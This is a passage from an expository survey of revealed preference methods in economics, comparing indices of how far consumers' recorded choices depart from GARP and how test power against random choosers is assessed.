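A more literal way to measure the distance to an optimal choice is to change the recorded quantities until they satisfy GARP. Varian applied this approach to firms in 1985, asking how much a firm's recorded inputs would have to change for it to be minimizing costs. *Coarse Revealed Preference* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that consumers are harder to study this way because their utility, unlike a firm's output, can't be observed.

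The *least-squares index*, as Chen and colleagues define it, measures the distance between the observed bundles and the closest set of bundles that some well-behaved utility function rationalizes at the same budgets. The distance is a weighted sum of squared changes in quantities, and one choice of weights converts the quantity changes into changes in budget shares.

When the agent bought x1, it spent 20 percent of its budget on the first good. If it had spent slightly more than a third, its bundle would have been too expensive at the other prices, and the cycle would disappear. This change moves 13.3 percent of the budget from the second good to the first, and the sum of the two squared changes is about 0.036. Changing x2 instead would require moving more than 33 percent of that budget.

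The smallest change is therefore to the purchase of x1, although the Varian index attributes the waste to the purchase of x2. Which purchase a researcher identifies as the mistake thus depends on the method. Both methods remove the comparison of x2 with x1. Varian's cuts the budget from which the agent chose x2 until x1 is unaffordable, while least squares moves x1 out of that budget.

Hu and colleagues measure distance by the largest change instead of a sum of squares. Their *perturbation index* is the smallest number κ such that the data can be made consistent without changing the share of any budget spent on any good by more than κ. In the running example it is 0.133.

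To test a value of κ, one first lists the bundles that each purchase could have been. Leaving ties aside, one then looks for a purchase with at least one possible bundle that is not strictly inside any of the budgets. Such a bundle could be the agent's favorite among those it bought, so one sets that purchase aside and repeats the search with the rest. If every purchase can be set aside, κ is large enough. At κ = 0.1, every possible version of x1 and of x2 lies inside the other purchase's budget, so the search fails at once. At κ = 0.15, one can set aside x1 and then x2. For 50 purchases, a complete check requires solving at most 22,100 small linear problems, and a binary search over κ then finds the index.

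The method can also compute de Clippel and Rozen's price-misperception measure by changing prices instead of quantities. Aguiar and Serrano (2015), in *Slutsky Matrix Norms and Revealed Preference Tests of Consumer Behaviour*, measure the smallest correction to an entire demand function's responses to prices.

### When the mistake is in the record

If the recorded quantities are wrong, the distance to consistency may reflect only measurement error. Varian's 1985 approach tests this possibility statistically. Suppose the true choices satisfy GARP and each recorded budget share contains an independent, normally distributed error. The smallest change to the recorded shares that restores GARP can't be larger than the actual errors, since removing those errors would also restore it. As in the money pump test for price errors, one rejects optimization if this smallest change is implausibly large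 for errors of the assumed size.

The running example has two independent errors, one per purchase, because with two goods one share determines the other. At the usual 5 percent level, the test rejects optimization if the errors have a standard deviation below about 5.4 percentage points. If the standard deviation is larger, the data could reasonably come from a perfect optimizer whose purchases were recorded inaccurately. Interpreting the test therefore requires knowing how accurate the records are. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-fit in optimizing models*, later argued for asking whether departures from optimization are economically important rather than statistically significant.

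Records can be wrong or incomplete in many ways. Besides the unrecorded coupons discussed above, de Clippel and Rozen mention, in an earlier version of their paper, taxes and overhead expenses that the researcher never sees. A shopper may also have noticed that the fruit was overripe and sensibly bought less of it at the same price.

Combining products into one category can create a violation, as an example from Hu and colleagues shows (the names of the goods are added here). A household buys bread and two kinds of cheese, but the record includes only its total spending on cheese.

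| | Price of bread | Price of cheddar | Price of brie | Bread bought | Spent on cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| Month 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |

The average price of cheese is 3 in both months. A researcher who treats cheese as a single good at that price will conclude that the household bought 3 units and then 1.5, and that these purchases violate GARP. But the household may have bought only cheddar in the first month. It would then have bought 3.6 units, and the first month's shopping would have cost 16.8 at the second month's prices. That is more than the 16.5 the household spent in the second month, so there would be no violation.

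In *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2018) test whether a whole population optimizes, without assuming a particular distribution for the measurement errors. Their hypothesis is that everyone's true prices and quantities satisfy inequalities like Afriat's. Errors can be related across goods and periods, but the test requires an assumption that some quantity calculated from them averages to zero. For a survey, one might assume that people report their total spending accurately on average, even if they misreport what they spent it on. Without such an assumption, the test could never reject optimization, because some set of errors can reconcile any data with it.

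Aguiar and Kashaev used survey data on Spanish households to test a stricter theory, in which people plan their spending over time and discount the future at a constant rate. Tests that ignored errors had rejected this theory. When Aguiar and Kashaev allowed for errors in reported consumption, they could not reject it for people living alone. They still rejected it for couples, and suggest that this is because couples combine two people's preferences.

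They also reanalyzed an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which most participants violated GARP. The result depended on the type of error they assumed. The test strongly rejected utility maximization if participants only made mistakes in carrying out their choices, but did not reject it if participants instead misperceived prices. Both versions assumed that the errors averaged zero.

Neither result identifies which individuals optimized, and failing to reject a theory doesn't establish it. In a laboratory, the computer records prices and choices exactly. A participant who misread the prices may have had consistent preferences but still chosen a worse bundle than the budget allowed.

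## How the measures compare and where they disagree

Different measures applied to the same choices can rank two agents' consistency differently. Kader's small data set with three goods, used for the example with a mean money pump index of 0.192, shows how this happens.

| Observation | Cost of x1 | Cost of x2 | Cost of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (2, 1, 4), agent buys x1 = (1, 1, 2) | 11 | 8 | 15 |
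| Prices (2, 3, 1), agent buys x2 = (1, 2, 1) | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Prices (2, 4, 3), agent buys x3 = (1, 1, 3) | 12 | 13 | 15 |

The agent spends 35 in total. When it bought x1, it could have afforded x2, and when it bought x2 or x3, it could have afforded either of the other bundles. These comparisons form three cycles: one between x1 and x2, one between x2 and x3, and one from x1 to x2 to x3 and back to x1.

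The cycle of x1 and x2 determines Afriat's index because it is the last to break as every budget shrinks by the same proportion. It breaks at the second purchase, when the agent spent 9 and x1 cost 7, so the index is 7/9, or 0.778. The other two cycles break once budgets fall just below 8/9 of their original size.

All three cycles pass through x2, so the measures that can adjust a single purchase all adjust the second one. Cutting that purchase's budget by 22.2 percent removes every cycle, which gives Varian cuts of 0, 0.222 and 0. Discarding the purchase also removes every cycle. For the minimum cost index, the comparisons to cancel are those of x2 with x1, worth 2, and x2 with x3, worth 1, because they have the smallest total value that removes every cycle. The index is therefore 3/35.

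A trader would gain the most by following the longer cycle, which yields 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, so the total money pump is 7 out of 35. The budget version of the swaps index is only 0.011, the cube of 2/9, which is the fraction the agent could have saved by buying x1 on the second occasion.

The next table compares these scores with those of the running example, in which the agent bought (0.4, 0.8) and then (1, 0).

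| Measure | Best score | Kader's data | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat index | 1 | 0.778 | 0.8 |
| Varian index, total cut | 0 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| Varian index, average cut | 0 | 0.074 | 0.1 |
| Houtman–Maks index, share kept | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| Minimum cost index | 0 | 0.086 | 0.1 |
| Money pump index, mean | 0 | 0.192 | 0.35 |
| Total money pump, share of spending | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
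| Swaps index, sum of budget shares | 0 | 0.011 | 0.04 |

The running example is more consistent according to the first two rows and less consistent according to the other six. Afriat's index depends only on the largest cut, which is slightly smaller in the running example. But that cut affects one purchase in two, compared with one in three in Kader's data, so averaging the cuts reverses the ranking. Researchers who use the Varian index can therefore get either ranking, depending on whether they report a total or an average. (The two scores in the last row are hard to compare, since the data sets have different numbers of goods.)

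A single cycle can score higher than the total money pump when both are measured as a share of spending. In Kader's data, trading x1 against x2 yields a profit of 5 on spending of 20, or 25 percent. But *Revealed preference with optimal transport* points out that the total, measured in money, is never less than the profit from a single cycle.

Much of the disagreement arises because economists designed the measures for different questions.

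| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Afriat index | What share of its budget must the agent have wasted on its worst purchase, whatever its preferences? |
| Varian index | How much must it have wasted over all its purchases? |
| Houtman–Maks index | How many of the purchases can one utility function explain? |
| Minimum cost index | How much money was at stake in the comparisons that one has to ignore? |
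| Money pump index, mean | What share of spending could a trader extract from an average cycle? |
| Total money pump | How much could the agent have saved by buying the same bundles in a different order? |
| Swaps index | How many better options did the agent pass over? |
| FOC-departure index | How far were the agent's trade-offs from market prices? |
| Least-squares and perturbation indices | How much would the recorded quantities have to change? |

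### Why no index is both continuous and accurate

Ideally, any index would be *continuous*, meaning that tiny changes in the data have tiny effects on the score, and *accurate*, meaning that a data set gets a perfect score if and only if it satisfies GARP. Chen and colleagues prove that no index for well-behaved utility functions has both properties.

The proof uses the example from the first section, in which an agent buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. These choices violate GARP only because of a tie, since (4, 4) also costs exactly 12 at the second prices. Suppose some index is both continuous and accurate, with 0 as the best score.

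1. Replace (4, 4) with the bundle (4 − 1/(3n), 4 + 2/(3n)), where n is a whole number. It still costs 12 at the first prices, because the agent gives up 1/(3n) of a good that costs 2 and gets 2/(3n) of a good that costs 1.
2. At the second prices the new bundle costs 12 + 1/n, which is more than the agent spent. The tie is gone, so there is no cycle and GARP holds. An accurate index must therefore be 0 for every n.
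3. As n grows, the new bundle gets as close as one likes to (4, 4). If a continuous index is 0 all the way there, it must also be 0 at (4, 4).
4. But with (4, 4) the data violate GARP, so an accurate index must be above 0. This is a contradiction.

The problem extends beyond this example. Chen and colleagues call a revealed preference cycle *weak* if it has at least one tie and *strong* if every comparison in it is strict. They prove that if a data set has only weak cycles, arbitrarily small changes to the bundles, with prices and spending unchanged, can make it satisfy GARP. Every continuous index must therefore give all such data sets a perfect score.

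The Afriat, Varian, swaps and least-squares indices are continuous but inaccurate, while the Houtman–Maks and money pump indices are accurate but discontinuous. The following table shows the difference for three versions of the first purchase, each costing 12.

| First purchase | Its cost at the second prices | GARP | Afriat | Houtman–Maks | Money pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.99, 4.02) | 12.03 | holds | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
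| (4, 4) | 12 | fails | 1 | 1 of 2 | 12.5% |
| (4.01, 3.98) | 11.97 | fails | 0.9975 | 1 of 2 | 12.6% |

The agent's purchase changes by a few hundredths of a unit between the first row and the last. Afriat's index barely changes, while the Houtman–Maks index falls from its best possible value to its worst and the money pump index rises from zero to an eighth of spending.

The four continuous indices can miss a GARP violation only if it depends on ties. Chen and colleagues call an index *essentially accurate* if a perfect score guarantees that the data either satisfy GARP or can be made to satisfy it by arbitrarily small changes to the bundles. Equivalently, every data set with a strong cycle must receive an imperfect score. All four continuous indices meet this requirement.

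Missing these violations can still matter. An agent whose choices form a weak cycle must have wasted some money, whatever its utility function. In the example, if (2, 5) is at least as good as (4, 4), the agent wasted at least a quarter of its budget on the first purchase. If (4, 4) is better, it wasted some money on the second, though possibly an arbitrarily small amount. If it keeps making the same purchases, these losses add up. A continuous index also gives the same perfect score to a record with one weak cycle and a record with a hundred, whereas the Houtman–Maks index can distinguish them.

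Chen and colleagues see no principled way to decide which property to give up. They warn that the results of a study of how consistency varies with wealth, for example, could depend heavily on the type of index if many people in the sample have choices close to a tie. Continuity seems the more useful property when quantities are recorded with error, since an exact tie is then probably an accident of rounding. If a computer recorded the choices exactly, there is less reason to ignore a violation.

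The conflict disappears for some narrower theories of choice. In the example, the total money pump is 3 − 1/n with the changed bundle and 3 with (4, 4), so it changes smoothly. It is also zero exactly when some well-behaved quasilinear utility function explains the data, so it is a continuous and accurate test of quasilinear utility. It is not an accurate test of GARP, because it is well above zero for the changed bundles, which satisfy GARP. The constrained version is zero exactly when GARP holds, but it jumps from 0 to 3 at (4, 4) because it does not allow the trader to lose money on any occasion. Chen and colleagues show that, in general, a measure can be both continuous and accurate if every limit of data sets that fit the theory also fits it. Quasilinear utility meets this condition, as does expected utility with risk aversion.

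### How often ties occur

Ties of this kind matter in practice, even though they require the agent to choose a bundle that lies exactly on another budget line. In *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, Murphy and Banerjee (2014) reviewed four experimental studies and found that in three of them, most violations had an Afriat index of 1. They call these "cost efficient violations". A researcher using only the index would have classified these participants as perfectly consistent.

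Experimenters often use round prices and let participants choose only whole units, so participants can easily choose the point where two budget lines cross. Murphy and Banerjee suggest designing experiments so that violations involving such points are rarer or impossible.

Andrews proves that if prices are drawn at random, then with probability one the Afriat index equals 1 if and only if the data satisfy GARP. Andrews assumes that the prices for each observation come from a continuous distribution and are independent of the prices for the others. Andrews also assumes that the agent spends its whole budget, that its choice depends only on its current prices and income, and that income is fixed or independent of prices.

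The proof considers one pair of observations at a time. A tie occurs when the bundle bought at observation s costs exactly the budget at observation t, which requires the prices at t to satisfy one equation. With two goods, the price pairs that satisfy it form a line in the plane of all price pairs, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on a given line. There are finitely many pairs of observations, so the probability of at least one tie is also zero. Without ties, every cycle is strong, so even its weakest link is a bundle that cost strictly less than the full budget, and the index is below 1.

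The condition that choices depend only on current prices excludes an agent who remembers earlier rounds. Such an agent could create a tie every time by choosing the point where the previous and current budget lines cross. Rounding prices to whole cents also technically violates the condition, although ties should remain rare if there are many possible prices.

Afriat's index is insensitive to violations that are nearly ties, even when prices are random. The purchase of (4.01, 3.98) in the table above still scores 0.9975.

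### Unstable preferences with equal or better scores

Echenique compares the measures using agents whose choices are inconsistent because their preferences change. Each agent has two "selves," and one of them makes each purchase. Each self always divides its budget among the goods in the same proportions, so its own purchases are consistent. An agent whose selves are more alike, or who is nearly always the same self, should score better.

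In one example, Alice and Bob each have a budget of 1 in each of ten periods. Each has a usual self who spends 10 percent of the budget on the first good and 90 percent on the second, and another self who does the reverse. Alice's other self shops only in period 10, whereas Bob's shops in every even period.

| Periods | Prices | Alice buys | Bob buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | (1/3, 1) | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.3, 0.9) |
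| 2, 4, 6, 8 | (1/2, 1/2) | (0.2, 1.8) | (1.8, 0.2) |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1.8, 0.2) | (1.8, 0.2) |

The bundle (1.8, 0.2) costs 0.8 at the odd-period prices, and (0.3, 0.9) costs 0.6 at the even-period prices, so the two bundles form a cycle whose weakest link is 0.8. Both records contain this cycle and neither contains one that is harder to break, so Alice and Bob both have an Afriat index of 0.8.

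Other measures separate them.

| Measure | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat index | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Houtman–Maks index, share kept | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Varian index, average cut | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Total money pump, share of spending | 0.06 | 0.3 |

Discarding Alice's purchase in period 10 leaves nine purchases that fit her usual preferences. Each of Bob's purchases in an odd period conflicts with each of his purchases in an even period, so one has to discard five. The Varian index also distinguishes them, because a 40 percent cut to one budget is enough to remove the conflicts in Alice's purchases, while removing Bob's requires a 20 percent cut to each of five budgets.

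This weakness of Afriat's index also appears in practice. Echenique cites Opatrny (2018), who found that a single observation often causes a low score.

Another of his examples has four goods and two purchases, the first at prices (2, 3, 1, 1) and the second at prices (1, 1, 2, 3). One self spends almost everything on the first two goods, and the other spends almost everything on the last two. The table omits the tiny amounts each self spends on the other goods.

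| | First purchase | Second purchase | Afriat index | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% on good 1, 50% on good 2 | 50% on good 3, 50% on good 4 | 0.417 | 58% |
| Agent B | 90% on good 1, 10% on good 2 | 90% on good 3, 10% on good 4 | 0.483 | 52% |

Echenique measures instability by the straight-line distance between the two lists of spending shares. This distance is 1 for agent A and about 1.28 for agent B, so B's preferences are less stable, yet B scores better on both indices. B also scores better on the Varian index, and the Houtman–Maks index is one of two observations for both agents, so switching to either measure doesn't resolve the disagreement.

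B gets better scores than A because of how prices change between the purchases. The price of good 1 falls by half and the price of good 2 by two-thirds. B first bought mostly good 1, so its first bundle would have cost 0.483 at the second prices, compared with 0.417 for A's. B therefore passed over a smaller saving than A did in its second purchase, and also in its first.

This example depends on the choice of distance, which Echenique admits is arbitrary. A and B are equally unstable if instability is the share of spending that moves to different goods, since both move almost their whole budget. The Alice and Bob example is more convincing because they have the same two selves and differ only in how often each self shops.

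The same changeable agent can also get very different scores at different prices. Suppose there are three goods, and one self spends 98 percent of its budget on the second good while the other spends 98 percent on the third. If the first self shops at prices (1, 1, 0.1) and the second at (1, 0.1, 1), the agent's Afriat index is about 0.2. If the second self instead shops at (0.1, 1, 1), there is no violation and the index is 1. The two pairs of budgets differ only in how the goods are labeled, so people who chose at random without favoring any good would do equally well on both. A researcher who used such people to compare how demanding the two tests are would find no difference.

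Echenique also sketches a measure of instability itself. It assigns each purchase a utility function that makes the purchase optimal, and keeps these functions as similar as possible. The remaining difference is zero exactly when a single function explains every purchase. Like the Afriat inequalities, the conditions on the functions are linear, so the calculation is manageable. For ordinary applied work, he recommends reporting several existing measures and discussing their strengths and weaknesses.

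### Testing the measures on simulated mistakes

Researchers can also test a measure by how well it recovers mistakes they put into the data. In *Computing and comparing measures of rationality*, Mononen (2023) compared the accuracy of the most common measures in simulations and found that a new type of measure, which combines the size of the violations with their number, outperformed the others. This fits the examples above, since Afriat's index and the Houtman–Maks index each capture only one of the two. But the results can depend on how the simulated agents make mistakes. A measure that does best when agents make many moderate errors may do worse when they make a few large ones.

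Researchers often treat a consistency score as an estimate of how frequently someone makes errors. Dembo argues in a job market paper that this is unreliable because, when choices contain random error, three existing measures are biased, not robust, or compatible with more than one error rate. Dembo instead estimates the error rates directly and finds rates between 5 and 14.5 percent for the middle half of the people in an earlier experiment.

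Some researchers have followed advice like Echenique's and report several measures. In *Improving Rationality by Increasing Attention*, Chung, Doren and colleagues gave 160 volunteers a placebo or one of three drugs that affect attention, then asked each to choose from 20 budgets. They computed the Afriat, Varian and swaps indices, counted revealed preference cycles, and counted choices of an option that was plainly worse than another. One drug, reboxetine, improved many of these measures relative to the placebo. This agreement makes the result less likely to depend on a particular formula, but it is weaker evidence than several separate experiments would provide, because all the scores come from the same 20 choices.

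### Ranking agents only when the ranking is clear

An index ranks every pair of people, even when they are inconsistent in such different ways that neither is obviously more rational. Ribeiro, in *Comparative Rationality*, proposes a criterion that leaves such pairs unranked. If two people choose from the same menus, the first is at least as rational as the second when the first person's choices are consistent on every group of these menus where the second person's are.

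Ribeiro illustrates the criterion with friends choosing beers. Here are three of them, with names added for the friends and the beers.

| Menu | Carla | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ale, bock, stout | ale | ale | ale |
| Ale, bock | ale | bock | ale |
| Bock, stout | stout | stout | bock |
| Ale, stout | stout | stout | stout |

Carla, Dan and Eve all choose ale from the full menu but choose stout when only ale and stout are available. Carla has no other inconsistency. Dan also chooses bock over ale, which is a second contradiction of his choice from the full menu. Eve chooses ale over bock, bock over stout, and stout over ale, so the choices from the three short menus form a cycle. Carla is therefore more rational than Dan or Eve by this criterion. Dan and Eve each have an inconsistency that the other lacks, so the criterion does not rank them against each other.

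The Houtman–Maks index gives all three the same score, because discarding one choice is enough for each. The swaps index requires one swap each for Carla and Eve and two for Dan, so it does not capture the difference between Carla and Eve. It also ranks Eve above Dan, while Ribeiro's criterion does not rank those two.

Ribeiro knows of no earlier index that always agrees with the criterion. In data from an experiment by Bouacida, the existing indices disagreed with at least 20 percent of the rankings the criterion could make. This is partly because some indices are coarse. The Houtman–Maks index sorted the participants into only 6 levels, while a variant Ribeiro built to agree with the criterion used 64.

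The criterion can also be interpreted in terms of prediction. Suppose an observer assumes that people maximize a stable preference and uses some of their choices to predict others. One person is at least as rational as another if, whenever this method mispredicts the first person, the same calculation for the second person is wrong too.

If GARP is the test of consistency, the criterion extends to purchases and ranks Echenique's Alice above Bob without any index. Every inconsistent selection of Alice's purchases includes period 10 and at least one odd period, and Bob's purchases in those periods are inconsistent too. The reverse does not hold, because Bob's first two purchases are inconsistent with each other and Alice's are not. But the criterion does not measure how much more rational Alice is, and it cannot compare people who faced different budgets.

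People also choose differently when they face the same menu again. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) develops a partial ordering for data on how often a person chooses each option. It converts these frequencies into a family of ordinary choice records, one for each value of a parameter, and checks whether each record is consistent. The ordering detects failures of transitivity and contradictions between choices from a menu and choices from a smaller menu contained in it. The comparison uses all the parameter values, so the paper does not propose a single correct one.

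## Whether the test could have caught a random chooser

A perfect score means little if an agent choosing at random would probably have got one too. Suppose the agent in the running example had 3 to spend on the second occasion instead of 1. Every bundle that costs 3 at the second prices, (1, 0.5), costs at least 1.5 at the first prices, (0.5, 1), when the agent had only 1 to spend. The first budget lies entirely inside the second, so the agent could not have afforded its later purchase on the first occasion. No cycle can form, and an agent choosing at random would satisfy GARP every time.

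Real households often face budgets like these. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, cite Blundell, Browning and Crawford's warning that GARP may be a weak test on annual data, because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable. Each year's budget then contains most or all of the previous year's.

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects inconsistency in an agent that does not optimize. Economists usually calculate it for an agent that chooses at random.

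### Two budgets that cross

With 1 to spend on each occasion, as in the original example, the budget lines cross at two-thirds of a unit of each good. A random chooser picks one point on each line, independently and with every point equally likely. The first line runs from 0 to 2 units of the first good, and the part inside the other budget runs from 0 to 2/3, so the first pick lands there with probability 1/3. By symmetry, the second pick lands inside the first budget with probability 1/3. GARP fails only if both happen, which has probability 1/9, or about 11 percent, so a random chooser passes the test eight times out of nine.

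If a random chooser's pick from one budget lands inside the other, its cost at the other budget's prices is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. When both picks do, the Afriat index is the larger of the two costs, which is below 0.8 with probability 0.6² = 0.36. Multiplying this by the chance that both picks land inside shows that 4 percent of all random choosers score below 0.8, so the agent in the running example did worse than 96 percent of them.

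More frequent violations by random choosers don't always make a better test. If the two prices were 0.98 and 1 instead of 0.5 and 1, they would violate GARP 24.5 percent of the time, but none could score below 0.98. The budgets would be so similar that even the worst contradiction would involve only a small saving.

### Bronars's method

Gary Becker had described consumers who choose randomly on their budget lines in 1962. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used such consumers to measure power. With many budgets, it is easiest to do this by simulation:

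1. Take the budgets that the real agent faced.
2. Pick a random bundle on each budget line.
3. Check whether the simulated choices violate GARP, and calculate their Afriat index if desired.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

The power of the test is the share of simulated random choosers that violate GARP. The distribution of their scores is a benchmark for the scores of real participants. *Who Is (More) Rational?*, by Choi, Kariv and colleagues, reports a portfolio experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults and a simulation of 25,000 random choosers with 25 budgets each. All the random choosers violated GARP, and their average Afriat index was 0.659, compared with 0.881 for the participants.

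The test's power, meaning the probability that a random chooser violates GARP, depends on how the random choices are generated. Bronars considered three methods. The first makes every point on the budget line equally likely, the second draws random budget shares with the same average for every good, and the third centers the random shares on those that people actually chose. Andreoni and colleagues applied all three to an experiment in which people divided money between themselves and someone else, and found power of 75, 59 and 44 percent respectively. Only 9 percent of the participants violated GARP, a much lower rate than for any of the three kinds of random chooser.

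Comparing scores with those of random choosers can change which measure is more favorable to an agent. The FOC-departure index is never smaller than one minus Afriat's index, so its raw scores are at least as harsh, but random choosers also get worse scores on it. De Clippel and Rozen show that, relative to random choice, some data sets look more rational on the FOC-departure index and others on Afriat's.

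### More realistic random choosers

Few people choose uniformly at random along a budget line. If budgets cross only where nobody wants to buy, Bronars's method can give a high estimate of the test's power even though the test would rarely detect inconsistency in real people's choices. In 2002, Andreoni and Miller therefore simulated participants by drawing each choice from those real participants had made on the same budget.

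Suppose two people, Fay and Gus, face the budgets of the running example.

| | First prices | Second prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fay | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.4, 1.2) |
| Gus | (1.6, 0.2) | (1, 0) |

Fay prefers the second good, Gus prefers the first, and both choose consistently. Drawing one choice from each column gives four equally likely combinations. One of them, Fay's first choice with Gus's second, is the running example and violates GARP, so the power is 25 percent. If Fay and Gus had both bought mostly whichever good was cheaper, no combination would violate GARP and the power would be zero. Bronars's method gives 11 percent in both cases. Andreoni and colleagues use a similar pair of examples to show that resampling can give higher or lower power than Bronars's method.

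The 25 percent figure has its own weakness, because it comes from combining two people with opposite tastes into someone more erratic than either. Andreoni and colleagues suggest drawing more often from people who made similar choices on the other budgets. The researcher must then decide how similar they have to be, since a very strict standard reproduces the original participants and a very loose one is the same as ordinary resampling.

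Researchers can also simulate agents that choose only partly at random. Choi and colleagues gave theirs a utility function U and made the probability of choosing a bundle x proportional to e^(γU(x)), so errors that lose more utility are less likely. At γ = 0 the choice is completely random, and as γ grows the agent gets closer to perfect optimization. *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2021) models agents that allocate only a fraction of their spending at random. Varying that fraction gives a power curve instead of a single number.

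These agents are useful because a test that always catches a random chooser may still miss someone who makes occasional mistakes or whose tastes change, like Echenique's agents with two selves.

### Predictive success

When choices pass a revealed preference test, it may be a triumph for the theory or a sign that "almost anything goes", as Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, put it. To tell the two apart, they use a measure that Reinhard Selten derived from axioms:

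predictive success = r − a,

where r is the share of agents who pass and a is the share of possible choices that would pass. In practice, a is one minus the power by Bronars's method. On the nested budgets everyone passes, but so does every possible choice, so predictive success is 1 − 1 = 0. On the crossing budgets, it is at most 1 − 8/9, or 0.11. It approaches 1 only if nearly everyone passes a test that random choosers nearly always fail, and it is negative if people do worse than random.

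Andreoni and colleagues report the pass rates needed to calculate it for the experiment on sharing money and for another in which people chose between gambles, trading the size of a prize against the chance of winning it.

| Experiment and test | People who pass | Random choosers who pass | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing, GARP | 91% | 25% | 0.66 |
| Gambles, GARP | 56% | 9% | 0.47 |
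| Sharing, Afriat index of at least 0.95 | 98% | 41% | 0.57 |
| Gambles, Afriat index of at least 0.95 | 86% | 20% | 0.66 |

Utility maximization predicts choices about sharing better than choices about gambles if the test is exact, but it predicts choices about gambles better if the test allows small violations. Many of the gamblers who failed the exact test had committed only small violations, so the looser test passed another 30 percent of the gamblers, compared with only another 11 percent of the random choosers.

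### What a cut-off of 0.90 or 0.95 means

Besides Varian's arbitrary 0.95, researchers often use a cut-off of 0.90 for the Afriat index. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reports that Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv adopted 0.90 in 2007 because most random choosers scored below it on the budgets in their experiment.

Their participants made 50 choices each, and a random chooser can be much more likely to pass the same cut-off in a shorter experiment. Suppose a random chooser repeatedly alternates between the two budgets of the running example. GARP fails if at least one pick from the first budget line lands inside the second budget and at least one pick from the second line lands inside the first. Each additional choice makes this more likely.

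| Number of choices | Violate GARP | Score at least 0.90 | Score at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 93% | 91% |
| 5 | 39% | 72% | 66% |
| 10 | 75% | 38% | 31% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A score of 0.90 is strong evidence against random choice when it is based on 50 choices, but most random choosers would reach it with only five. Researchers who use shopping data therefore need long records for each shopper. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, for example, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept only shoppers who had bought both meat and vegetables in 24 consecutive months.

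Having more goods can also make a random chooser harder to catch. Suppose there are ten goods, of which five cost 0.5 on the first occasion and 1 on the second, and the other five the reverse. A random pick falls inside the other occasion's budget only if less than a third of the money goes to the five goods that are cheaper when the pick is made. The probability of this was 1/3 with one good of each kind, but it is only about 14 percent with five of each, because random spending across many goods tends to split more evenly between the two groups. After two choices, only 2 percent of random choosers violate GARP, and 99.6 percent score at least 0.90.

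### Shifting the burden of proof

The statistical tests for errors in recorded prices and quantities assume that the agent optimizes unless the data contradict that assumption. Cherchye and colleagues instead assume that the agent chooses at random, and reject this only if the choices are more consistent than chance can plausibly explain. Each agent therefore has its own cut-off for how consistent the choices must be.

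Their random consumer draws the proportions in which it buys the goods from some fixed distribution, without looking at prices or income. The distribution can be anything, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that it is uniform. If the consumer really ignores its budgets, the proportions it chose on Monday could just as easily have come up on Tuesday. The test uses this as follows:

1. Calculate the Afriat index of the actual choices.
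2. Shuffle the proportions among the budgets, scaling each bundle so that it uses up its new budget.
3. Calculate the index for every possible order, or for a large random sample of orders.
4. Find the share of orders that score at least as high as the actual one. This is the p-value, and a small one is evidence against random choice.

In the running example, the agent bought the goods in proportions of 1 to 2 and then bought only the first good. Swapping these proportions gives (2, 0) at the first prices and (0.5, 1) at the second. These choices satisfy GARP and score 1. Both orders score at least the observed 0.8, so the p-value is 1 and the test gives no evidence against random choice. If the agent had made the consistent choices instead, the p-value would still have been 1/2, since one of the two orders scores 1. Four choices have 24 orders, so at least four choices are needed for a p-value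 below 5 percent.

Cherchye and colleagues illustrate the test with nine choices that score 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible orders, 2.49 percent score at least as high. The test therefore rejects random choice at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level, although 0.984 is well above both of the usual cut-offs for the score.

They also simulated nearly perfect optimizers, with scores of at least 0.99. With two goods, the test at the 5 percent level recognized only 2 percent of them from six choices, 63 percent from ten, and all of them from twenty. With eight choices, it recognized 22 percent of the agents when there were two goods and 87 percent when there were eight. This is consistent with the ten-good example, where a fixed cut-off became easier for random choosers to reach, because here the cut-off adjusts to each data set.

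Some optimizers cannot meet the new burden of proof. Someone who wants exactly two units of cereal with every unit of milk will buy them in that proportion at any prices. Shuffling identical proportions changes nothing, so the p-value is always 1. Cherchye and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that more of any one good always makes the agent better off. But people who buy in nearly fixed proportions will still be hard to tell from random choosers, so failing the test does not prove irrationality. In the supermarket data used for the money pump index, households had an average Afriat index of 0.95, yet the test rejected random choice at the 5 percent level for only 30 percent of them.

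### When each participant gets different budgets

Many experiments draw budgets at random for each participant, so some people get a test that is easier to pass than others do. Experimenters usually compare everyone with one pool of simulated random choosers, each with newly drawn budgets. Mahmood and Rehbeck (2022), in *Correcting for Random Budgets in Revealed Preference Experiments*, instead simulate 500 random choosers on each participant's own budgets and calculate the percentage that the participant outscored.

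The budgets a participant happens to draw noticeably affect how random choosers score. In an experiment with 93 participants and 50 budgets each, the average Afriat index of simulated random choosers was as low as 0.58 on some participants' budgets and as high as 0.72 on others'. Subtracting this average from the participant's own score gives an individual version of predictive success. On the two budgets of the running example, random choosers average 0.98, so the agent's score of 0.8 becomes −0.18.

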